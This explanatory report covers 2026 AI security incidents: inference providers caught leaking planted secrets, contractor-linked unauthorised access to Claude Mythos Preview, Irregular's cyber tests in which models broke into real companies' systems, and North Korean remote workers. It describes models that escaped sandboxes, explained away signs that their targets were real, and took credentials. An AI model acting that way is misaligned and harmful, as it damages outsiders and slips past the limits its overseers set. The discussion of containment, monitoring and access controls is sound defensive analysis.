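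Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, including web addresses, passwords, references to private code and keys to empty accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The team put each secret into only one prompt and sent it to only one provider, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*. It also controlled the servers and accounts the secrets led to. If anyone opened one of the addresses or tried one of the keys, the team could look up which prompt had contained it and which provider had received that prompt.

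Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from at least three providers. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and none of the three knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and these contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some keys within hours, used them to search for more credentials and attempted to create their own accounts. The same providers were handling real customers' requests at the time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026).

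Some of the stolen keys had been in requests that the provider rejected before any model processed them. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) concludes that the thieves were reading traffic at the entrance to the provider's systems. This also explains why Zero Data Retention, a common privacy setting, failed to protect some of the stolen requests in two of the three breaches. Under that setting, a provider promises not to store prompts and answers routinely once it has dealt with a request, but an intruder can still copy a prompt as it arrives.

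Other leaks involved no intruder. One marketplace, which Moore did not name, sends each request to the cheapest seller, who can read it by switching on a log. The sellers the team traced appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to Dragos's test servers one after another. Prices there are low partly because of who does the work, as can also happen with a chain of staffing firms.

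The team also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those whose settings forbade data collection or storage. On 24 November the Chinese developer MiniMax said that its security monitoring had been extracting addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically opening some of those addresses. The company said it had switched this off for the routes concerned and deleted the addresses from its security logs. It also said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached anyone else, apart from the opened addresses.

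OpenRouter responded on 22 November by dropping three providers and withdrawing the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, which are providers' entry points for particular models. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it said that researchers had flagged some of these and that it had removed others as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December it had not named the three providers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that endpoints must pass a check to regain the label.

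Use of an AWS key is stronger evidence of theft than an opened web address. A security scanner may open an address to check whether it is dangerous, but nobody has an innocent reason to take an AWS key from a stranger's prompt, log in and try to create new users. The count of three is a minimum because the test detects only thieves who use what they steal. It would miss a spy who quietly read prompts to learn about a company's research.

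The test also covered services that run models for customers, not AI developers' internal research systems. It matters to developers because of what their staff and suppliers type into such services. Scale's contributors had pasted a chatbot's reasoning into their work, and anyone who gets help that way may first paste the client's question or grading guide into the chatbot. If they use a cheap reseller, a stranger can read the guide even if the developer, the data supplier and the contractor's own computer are all secure.

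Dragos advises companies to plant secrets of this kind in their own traffic, and an AI developer could do the same with its suppliers. It might put a different fake key in each supplier's copy of a grading guide and watch for anyone trying one. This would have a fair chance of catching a criminal looking for passwords to sell, but a competitor who wanted the grading guide itself would have no reason to try the key.

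## Access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, 2026

Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, because its skill at finding security flaws could also help attackers. A small online group that included a worker at an Anthropic contractor reportedly began using it the same day. Information from the Mercor breach helped the group reach the model. There is no sign that anyone copied the model's weights.

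### Why Anthropic limited the release

Mythos Preview found software flaws that people had missed for decades. An attacker who finds such a flaw before the company repairs it can use it to break in. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

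Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, early access so that they could strengthen their own security before a wider release. This head start would be less useful if attackers had the model too. Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reports that Anthropic later added roughly 150 organisations, and that the earlier partners had found more than 10,000 critical flaws. Anthropic also warned that competitors might release similar models within 6 to 12 months, so even perfect secrecy would have preserved the head start only temporarily.

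The secrecy had already failed once. Fortune learned that the model existed from a database that Anthropic had left open to the public.

### Bloomberg's account

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, relied on documents and an anonymous source who feared reprisal. The source said that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access to the model on 7 April and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) quotes further details from the reporting, including that the users belonged to a Discord channel that looks for information about unreleased AI models and that they had also accessed other unreleased Anthropic models.

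One member of the group had access to Anthropic's systems through contract work evaluating its models, according to Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*. The group combined this access with information about Anthropic's other models from the Mercor breach.

The person showed screenshots to Bloomberg and demonstrated the model live. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use Mythos Preview that day, but weaker evidence of what they had used it for. Someone who had used it to search for flaws in a bank's software would have good reason not to tell a reporter. Complete logs of the group's prompts could settle the question, if Anthropic or its supplier kept them.

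Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic's restrictions had therefore kept the model from an important defender without stopping some hobbyists from getting it.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. The episode suggests that a government could have used the model, since an intelligence agency can recruit a contractor, and Lapsus$ was auctioning what it said it had stolen from Mercor. It is not evidence that any government did so.

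Lindner also thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 partner companies probably had access. That may be true in general, but the public accounts trace this case to a contractor and do not implicate any partners, so a shorter list of partners would probably not have prevented it.

Daring Fireball argued that either Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, which made the lapse colossal, or Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The group's apparently harmless use is weak evidence either way, because a model that is dangerous when a skilled attacker uses it may do no damage when used by enthusiasts who only want to try it.

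### Anthropic's response

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems that an outside supplier uses for its work with Anthropic. In its statement, Anthropic did not confirm the access or name the supplier. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the supplier's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

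This early finding came a day after the story broke. A computer holding the model's weights must have answered the group's prompts, so the assurance presumably means that the group could do no more on that computer than an authorised user could. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* noted that nobody had publicly confirmed the scope, duration or extent of the access. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

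### Using a model and holding its weights

When someone uses a model over the internet, their question goes to a computer that holds the weights, and only the answer comes back. The company running that computer can record the question, refuse to answer it, limit how many questions the person sends, or close the account. Someone who copies the weights escapes these controls. They can run the model on their own machines, train it further to remove its refusals, and share the weights with anyone.

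Meta lost control of a model in this way in 2023. It sent LLaMA, a model under development, to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, includes the case as an example. Meta could not withdraw the downloaded copies, whereas Anthropic could cut off the Discord group as soon as it worked out which access the group was using.

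Heavy use can still amount to theft. Hurel and colleagues define model theft as acquiring a working copy of a model, whether by taking its weights or by distillation from its answers. If five people had each typed 100 questions a day for the 14 days before Bloomberg's report, they would have collected 7,000 answers. A program sending one question a second would have collected about 1.2 million over the same period. Nobody has reported that the group did anything like this, and a limit on requests would make it much harder.

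An attacker may not need a copy of the model. Someone who used Mythos Preview to find flaws in a hospital's software during those two weeks would still know about them after Anthropic closed the account.

### Why outsiders need unreleased models

If Anthropic had kept outsiders away from Mythos Preview until its release, its partners could not have used it to repair their software, and independent testers could not have examined it beforehand. Outside testers check, among other things, whether a model could help someone build weapons or automate cyberattacks, whether it secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and whether people can get around its safeguards. Developers run such tests too, but Hurel and colleagues warn that working quickly and under commercial pressure may leave developers with blind spots.

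Anthropic says outside partners offer more varied test environments than it could build alone. But in several cybersecurity tests that one partner built, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Testers sometimes need a more dangerous version of a model than the public will get, because they may have to use it before the developer adds safeguards to find out what it can do. The developer therefore has to decide exactly what each tester can access, monitor how they use it, and withdraw access when the work ends.

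### The kinds of access in RUSI's paper

Hurel and colleagues proposed a common way to make these decisions. They held three workshops between October and December 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and drew on 39 experts, including people from AI developers and testing organisations. Google funded the project. One of the project's aims was to clarify vague language. For instance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers that sign it to giving outside testers "sufficient access" but does not define the phrase.

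The paper distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, and may let the tester train the model further. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and detailed records of how the developer built the model.

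The paper also divides access into seven types according to what the tester can reach, and rates how much each type contributes to various risks. It rates a risk as high if the attack would be much harder without that type of access.

| Type of access | What the tester may reach | Risks with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The model's answers, refusals and sometimes raw reasoning | Getting around safeguards |
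| Reading the model's internals | Weights, design and internal activity | Model theft; accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Further training; changes to weights or safeguards | Tampering; getting around safeguards; use in attacks; access that outlasts its purpose |
| Configuration | The developer's standing instructions and settings | None |
| Training and evaluation data | Datasets, test results and plans for dealing with threats | Rebuilding the model from knowledge of its training; accidental exposure |
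| Tools and surroundings | Running code, network connections and login tokens | Access that outlasts its purpose |
| Computing infrastructure | Servers, hardware and network details | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts its purpose |

The authors call these ratings indicative, expect to revise them, and say they may change with the context. By Bloomberg's account, the Discord group had the first type of access, which the authors rate among the least risky overall. That rating seems too low for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic restricted the model over what people could do with its answers, and an attacker can get those just by asking questions. The authors do rate the risk that such access will contribute to real-world attacks as medium.

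### The proposed safeguards and what they cost testers

In Hurel and colleagues' approach, a developer first identifies the risks that come with a type of access, then chooses safeguards against those risks, instead of tying safeguards directly to the type of access.

For a tester who only asks questions, the safeguards include limits on requests, a connection that works only for the agreed task, and checks for patterns that suggest distillation. The contract would also forbid saving answers for distillation. A tester who reads the weights would go through security screening and work in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, with no way to export files. Anyone who retrains the model would do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cannot spread.

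For training data, the paper recommends giving access only to people who need it and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to prevent anyone from working out individual records. Testers who use the developer's tools or servers would need a physical security key to log in, and their credentials would expire automatically. The developer would also assess the testing firm's security before granting access.

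Tampering is the only one of the paper's main risk categories without its own set of safeguards, even though the paper describes permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access. The sandbox, listed among the protections against people getting around a model's refusals, covers part of the problem. It would not by itself reveal whether a tester had planted a hidden behaviour in a model that the developer later used elsewhere.

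The paper gives no figures for how much money or time any of this takes, but it explains that tighter access can make tests worse. Black-box testers can try only a limited number of questions, and because they cannot look inside the model, they may misunderstand why it gave an answer.

A limit on requests makes rare problems especially hard to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can make 1,000 attempts has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1,000). With 30,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. But a program that monitors for distillation might well flag someone who sends 30,000 similar questions, so the developer would need to know in advance what the tester plans.

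Secure environments also have drawbacks. A tester who cannot keep transcripts will find it harder to compare one model with the next. If the developer records every session, it sees the tester's questions and could train a later model to answer them well, which would make the test less informative. Screening takes up testing time, which is often short before a release. A tester with ten working days might spend three of them waiting for clearance.

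### Which safeguards bear on the Mythos case

A secure enclave for the weights would not have stopped the Discord group, which did not need them. Automatic expiry of access would have helped only if the contractor's work had ended, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the group's member as a current contractor. Background screening might not have helped either, because someone who likes trying unreleased models may have a clean record.

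Restricting the contractor's access to the agreed task would probably have helped most. If the contractor was supposed to evaluate other models, their account should not have worked with Mythos Preview, however much the group knew about Anthropic's systems. But Anthropic has not said which models the contractor was allowed to use. If Mythos Preview was one of them, the failure was that other people could share the access. Requiring a physical key at each login would have made sharing harder, but the contractor could still have logged in and let someone else use the session.

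Monitoring use of the model might have caught either problem. The group reportedly used it for two weeks, and hobbyists trying a new model probably ask different questions from someone working on an assignment. Several people using one contractor's access might also have connected from different places or at odd hours. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg published its report.

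Hurel and colleagues also recommend "assume breach", which means planning as though an attacker has already got in somewhere. Mercor disclosed its breach on 31 March, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. From that day, Anthropic could have treated everything Mercor knew about Anthropic's systems as public, and checked that none of it would help someone reach a restricted model. But Anthropic had only a week, and may not yet have known what the thieves had taken.

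Developers can also vet each user. The paper mentions Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI launched in February 2026 that vets cybersecurity researchers before giving them models with fewer restrictions. If a developer can link every account to a named person, it knows whom to question about suspicious activity. Making that link is harder when a supplier manages its own workers' accounts.

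The supplier's role also affects who should operate the safeguards. The paper makes developers responsible for the technical safeguards, and developers and testers jointly responsible for most of the procedures and contracts. Anthropic could have asked the supplier to control who used its environment, or checked each request itself before it reached the model. Checking each request itself seems more dependable, because requests from any supplier would have to pass that check.

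The authors want developers to share information about security incidents so that others can improve their protections. Anthropic's findings would help, particularly on whether the contractor had permission to use Mythos Preview and how the company discovered the access. Without them, other developers have little information beyond one anonymous person's account.

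## Irregular's security tests for four AI developers, 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems while the outside firm Irregular was testing them, in some cases taking login details or reaching private data. The models were meant to attack imaginary companies on a closed network, but the network was connected to the internet. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had no evidence of any customer losing data. Unlike the Mercor breach, which had threatened the developers' own secrets, this failure mainly harmed outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test.

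### Why developers hire outside firms to test hacking skills

Before releasing a model, developers need to know how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, so that they can choose suitable safeguards. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester sets up an imaginary company's network, hides secret information on one of the machines, and tells the model to break in and find it.

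Few people can build such a network convincingly, and a developer needs them mainly in the days before a release. Outside testers also bring their own methods. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early models since GPT-4, and it lets the testers decide how to examine a particular skill. For GPT-5, these skills included offensive cyber operations. Such tests may catch problems in the blind spots that RUSI warned about in its paper.

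Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, specialises in security tests for AI developers. According to ComplexDiscovery, the Tel Aviv company raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, which Irregular summarises in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

Older tests measured one skill at a time. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* explains that real attackers have to link many different tasks, so the firm began to simulate whole attacks. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database the employee had no permission to open. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on at least two models, the new one and an older one for comparison, and delivers results in 48 to 72 hours.

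The models run without the public versions' filters against hacking requests, so containment depends largely on the test environment.

### Who set up the tests and who could have checked them

Irregular built the environments. Anthropic told its models in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, and Anthropic says that neither company knew this was false.

Anthropic blamed both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggest different mistakes. A misconfiguration would mean that somebody got a setting wrong when both companies wanted the network closed. If there was a misunderstanding, the testing firm might have left the connection on because it thought the customer wanted a realistic test, while the customer assumed it was off. Irregular called the internet access unintentional, which fits a wrong setting. But it also promised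 to agree each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with its customers, which would do little good if a wrong setting had been the only problem. Neither company has explained exactly what it expected the other to do.

Irregular's engineers also mistakenly gave the fictional company in the malicious-employee scenario a name that matched a real, little-known web domain, which their background check had missed. The models' instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target, but in a handful of runs the models went to the real domain instead. The matching name would have done no harm on a closed network, and some of Anthropic's incidents arose in other scenarios, so the open connection was the more basic fault.

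According to Anthropic, both companies could have checked the internet connections before the tests, watched the logs during them, or read the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Checking the connections would have been by far the easiest. An engineer who tried to open an outside website from a test machine with the same settings as in the real test would have found the problem in a minute.

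Reading transcripts is a much weaker check because the models rarely used the connection to attack anyone. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had done so. Someone who read the transcripts of 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

In its defence, Irregular similarly said that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said it seemed like a problem to solve "before offering your testing services", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular's explanation is also weaker for a test that should be closed, because any connection to an outside address,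 apart from the link to the model itself, is a fault whether or not the traffic looks malicious.

Monitoring can work even when testers deliberately allow internet access, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did in a separate test that began on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). The monitoring came too late to prevent the models' first unauthorised actions, but AISI found them within three days, while some incidents in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for months.

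Anthropic's own security work also had a gap. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this effort left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

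### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic noticed the problem first, but only because a different incident at OpenAI prompted it to search its own records. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its search two days later. By 30 July it had managed to reach two affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

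| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 causes the first known incident, which Anthropic does not find until August |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and notifies the organisations affected |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
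| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms its incident; Irregular declines to say whether other customers were affected |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. The exception was Anthropic, which had notified Irregular.

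OpenAI dealt with three incidents that summer, only one of which involved Irregular. In that one, models in Irregular's capture-the-flag test reached a real website whose name matched the imaginary target. OpenAI states that this was separate from the Hugging Face break-in, in which its models escaped by exploiting a software flaw. Its post of 4 August also covers the AISI test, where the internet access was deliberate. News coverage confused some of these incidents. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI identified that model only in connection with AISI.

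According to IBM, Meta also said that a testing misconfiguration had given its model unintended internet access. Google was the last to confirm its case, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. The tests took place in May, but if Google first learned of the break-ins from Irregular in late July, it kept quiet for about seven weeks. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information from the three companies, and Google said it had informed them. If it did so promptly, the delay in telling the public probably did them little harm. The delay still left everyone else with an incomplete count of the incidents.

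### Irregular's claim that it was a single issue

In early August a reporter asked Irregular whether any customers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and they could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If Google was among the developers Irregular had warned in late July, the firm already knew that another customer had been affected. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could perhaps have confirmed another case without naming the customer.

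A week later, Irregular wrote that it had timed its own account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment for another five weeks. Later in the same post, Irregular wrote that it had given only "some of the relevant parties" time to complete their disclosures, which fits the facts better.

Irregular said that all the public disclosures concerned the same underlying issue, which had begun in a single scenario. In September it confirmed that Google's case was part of that issue. A common cause is plausible, since all four developers' models found an internet connection that should not have been there. The single-scenario claim is harder to accept, because Anthropic had already said that its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Only one of those matches the scenario with the real company's name.

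Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The difference affects what Irregular has to repair. The firm can switch off a single faulty scenario, but if the connection was open in several, it has to check every environment it runs, including those in which no model has yet misbehaved. Irregular has not published a total number of incidents, so its customers' disclosures are still the best source for one. AISI did report how many incidents its own test produced, which models were involved and when it detected the incidents.

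### Supplier failure or model failure

Constantin argues that one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing suppliers, while four developers separately losing control of four models would be a problem with the models. Anthropic at first took a similar view, saying in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure because the models had been told they were in a simulation and had acted on that basis.

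Anthropic later changed its mind after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. It concluded that its models had explained away signs that their targets were real and had been too willing to risk harm to finish the task. It still believes that a closed network would have prevented all the incidents. Irregular therefore bears much of the responsibility for the connection, but a developer that supplies a model with its filters removed is also responsible for how that model behaves when containment fails. Anthropic can study and change the model's behaviour, whereas Irregular can only test it.

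Legal responsibility is less clear. None of the companies appears to have published its contract with Irregular. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether the affected organisations were considering legal action and whether law enforcement had been in touch about possible computer misuse offences, but none of them answered. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible way to get the repairs done, but it does not settle who should compensate a company whose systems a model broke into.

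### Whether outside testing is worth the risk

Several competitors relied on Irregular, as they had on Mercor, and one supplier's mistake affected them all. Sharing a supplier also had an advantage, because once Anthropic had found the open connection and told Irregular, the firm could warn OpenAI within two days. If each developer had built its own faulty environment, Anthropic would have fixed only its own. The others might have searched their records after reading Anthropic's post, but they would have had to find their own mistakes.

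A developer that hires hacking specialists may trust their expertise and assume that they have secured their own network, while the specialists assume that the developer has reviewed the set-up and will object if something is wrong. Each company can then skip a check because it believes the other has done it. Doing all the work in-house avoids this problem, but security can still fail. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had escaped from an internal test.

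Outside testers are also not fully independent, because developers hire and pay them. Irregular timed its public account to fit its customers' plans. A developer can also limit what an outside reviewer examines. In the separate Hugging Face case, Fortune (2026) criticised the limits OpenAI had put on the investigation and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer did the same after a crash.

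Anthropic has offered broader access to METR, the independent group that it also allowed into its internal systems for safety reviews. Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees can share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's review, Anthropic's staff found a set that their first search had missed, which contained the January incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million of these for one of Anthropic's models to read. Anthropic found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

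According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could run a search of that size, and legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that looks less carefully will therefore have less to report. Outside reviewers can reduce the temptation to search less if they choose which records to read.

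### New checks on outside testers

Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them only under new rules. By 31 August it had asked every organisation that tests such models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows. It has not said whether its contracts now include these practices.

By default, the test environment connects only to the model, and the tester confirms this before every evaluation. The tester stores the access keys for the model outside the environment so that the model cannot take them. Before the real test, a copy of the model tries to escape while people watch closely. The tester also checks beforehand that the exercise can be solved, because models that cannot reach their assigned target tend to look for another one, as happened in some of Irregular's tests.

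Testers should also tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the first instruction still applies, but the second is false and may lead the model to conclude that everything it can reach is part of the simulation. Finally, a monitor follows each run live, and if the model leaves the permitted area, it alerts a person and ends the exercise.

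These rules would have addressed the known causes of the incidents, but most depend on the tester to carry them out, so a developer that only collected signed commitments would again be relying on the supplier's word. Anthropic also built its own system for blocking escape attempts and has promised more rigorous checks of its suppliers.

OpenAI announced a review of its outside testing, including how it agrees on the limits of a test, when it allows internet access and how quickly testers must report an incident. Google said it had revised its testing procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular disabled the scenario with the real company's name, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to question the firm's assumptions about containment. It also plans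 to recheck invented company names before each run, in case someone has registered a matching domain. Woodward objected that Irregular gave no dates for its improvements, named nobody responsible for them and offered outsiders no way to verify them.

Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo conceded in an interview with Calcalist that "we still have a lot to improve". OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue working with the firm. OpenAI had dropped Mixpanel, a web analytics company, after a leak of customer data the year before, but a company like that is much easier to replace than one that can simulate a whole cyberattack.

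Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers have internet access and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic will consider exceptions for unreleased models if both Anthropic and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far. For other tests, the tester could download the necessary tools beforehand and put them inside the closed network, though this would make the tests somewhat less realistic.

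The new checks also take time. If preparing and testing the environment added a day to a job that Irregular normally finishes in two, the developer would have to wait three days for the results or accept fewer simulations.

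## North Korean workers in remote jobs, 2024 to 2026

North Korea's government has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad under false or borrowed identities, and it keeps most of their wages. An employer may think its new engineer lives in Florida when the person is working from North Korea, China or Russia. In the incidents at Scale AI, Mercor and Irregular, by contrast, the AI developers knew which firms they had hired. US prosecutors say one North Korean worker accessed export-controlled files at a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a hire at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI.

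### How the scheme works

United Nations sanctions have barred companies from employing North Koreans since 2017, so a worker needs a name that will pass a background check. Some workers steal identities, and others buy them from brokers for $20 to $200 per item, according to *People, Process, Personas*, a study by Nisos, an American investigations firm that infiltrated one group. A few people lend workers their own identities. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) describes John Kurrle, a 62-year-old in Virginia with a top secret clearance, who let others apply for jobs as him. They sent at least 88 applications and received nine offers between June and October 2025.

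The worker also needs helpers in the employer's country. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) lists tasks that workers pay Americans to do, including appearing on camera, attending interviews, taking drug tests, giving fingerprints and looking after laptops. A home where a helper keeps several employers' laptops running is called a laptop farm. Employers mail the laptops there, and the helper connects them to the internet. Often the helper also plugs in a small device, such as a PiKVM, that lets someone far away see the screen and use the keyboard and mouse. The laptop appears to the employer to be in an American home because it is actually there.

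Some workers do the job themselves, while others pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, a fraction of the salary to do it. The person reading the employer's files may then be someone nobody at the company knows, like Ana's classmate in the earlier example of a subcontracting chain.

The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85–90% of the money these workers earn. *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025) reports that workers who miss their earnings targets face beatings, prison and threats to their families. PSCORE, a South Korean group that helps North Korean refugees, regards the workers as victims of forced labour as well as perpetrators of fraud.

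### Why remote hiring and staffing agencies make it easier

When an applicant uses a stolen identity, a background check returns the victim's record. It can confirm that the named person exists and has no convictions, but not that the applicant is that person. A manager in an office would soon notice if a new employee looked nothing like the passport photograph, but when the job is fully remote, nobody may ever see the person, the passport and the laptop together.

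References can also be false. Members of the group that Nisos infiltrated vouched for one another's invented work histories, so an employer who called a reference might have reached another impostor.

Different people also see different parts of the evidence, and they may not talk to each other. A recruiter sees the CV, human resources sees the bank details, and security staff see the logins. Sarah Kern of the security company Sophos said in Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* that there was "not one giant red flag to point to", only small signs that someone has to put together.

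When a company hires through a staffing agency, the agency may interview the worker and check the documents, while the client assumes that this was done properly and sends a laptop. Kapko reports that North Korea concentrates on contractor roles because they are the easiest to get. Amazon's one publicly known impostor came through a contractor, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

Some helpers have set up their own intermediary companies. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey created shell companies with names such as Hopana Tech and Independent Lab, and gave them websites, so that overseas workers seemed to belong to real American businesses. Staffing and consulting firms are also targets. One group applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025, including many staffing and consulting firms, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT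 Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). An impostor accepted by a staffing firm may be able to work for several of its clients without a new check at each.

### What AI tools changed

Applicants now use AI at every stage. They use chatbots to write CVs that match the job advertisement and image tools to alter photographs. During video interviews, some read answers that a chatbot displays over the interviewer's picture. Evan Gordenker of the security company Palo Alto Networks described software that changed a North Korean accent into an American-sounding one during live interviews (Fortune, 2026). CrowdStrike, another security company, thinks applicants very likely also use live face-swapping, which would let one person interview several times for the same job.

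Some of these workers still rely on AI after they are hired. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers who used its Claude models showed a "complete dependency on AI to function in technical roles". Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to the scheme, according to Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025).

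Anthropic could observe only people who used Claude, and probably noticed the heaviest users first. Other impostors are skilled. When Google's investigators told one employer that a member of its staff was probably North Korean, the employer replied that they had better be right, "because that is my best guy". Employers therefore cannot rely on poor work to expose an impostor.

### How large the scheme is

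The most widely quoted figure comes from CrowdStrike, which found that North Korean workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in the year to mid-2025, 220% more than the year before. That implies about 100 companies in the earlier year (320 ÷ 3.2). Gerut (2025), in *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*, presents the figure as a count of companies, while Axios describes it as a count of incidents that CrowdStrike investigated. The figure covers only CrowdStrike's own casework, so it excludes infiltrations at companies the firm never examined. Some of the increase may also have come from employers starting to look for these workers after reading about the scheme.

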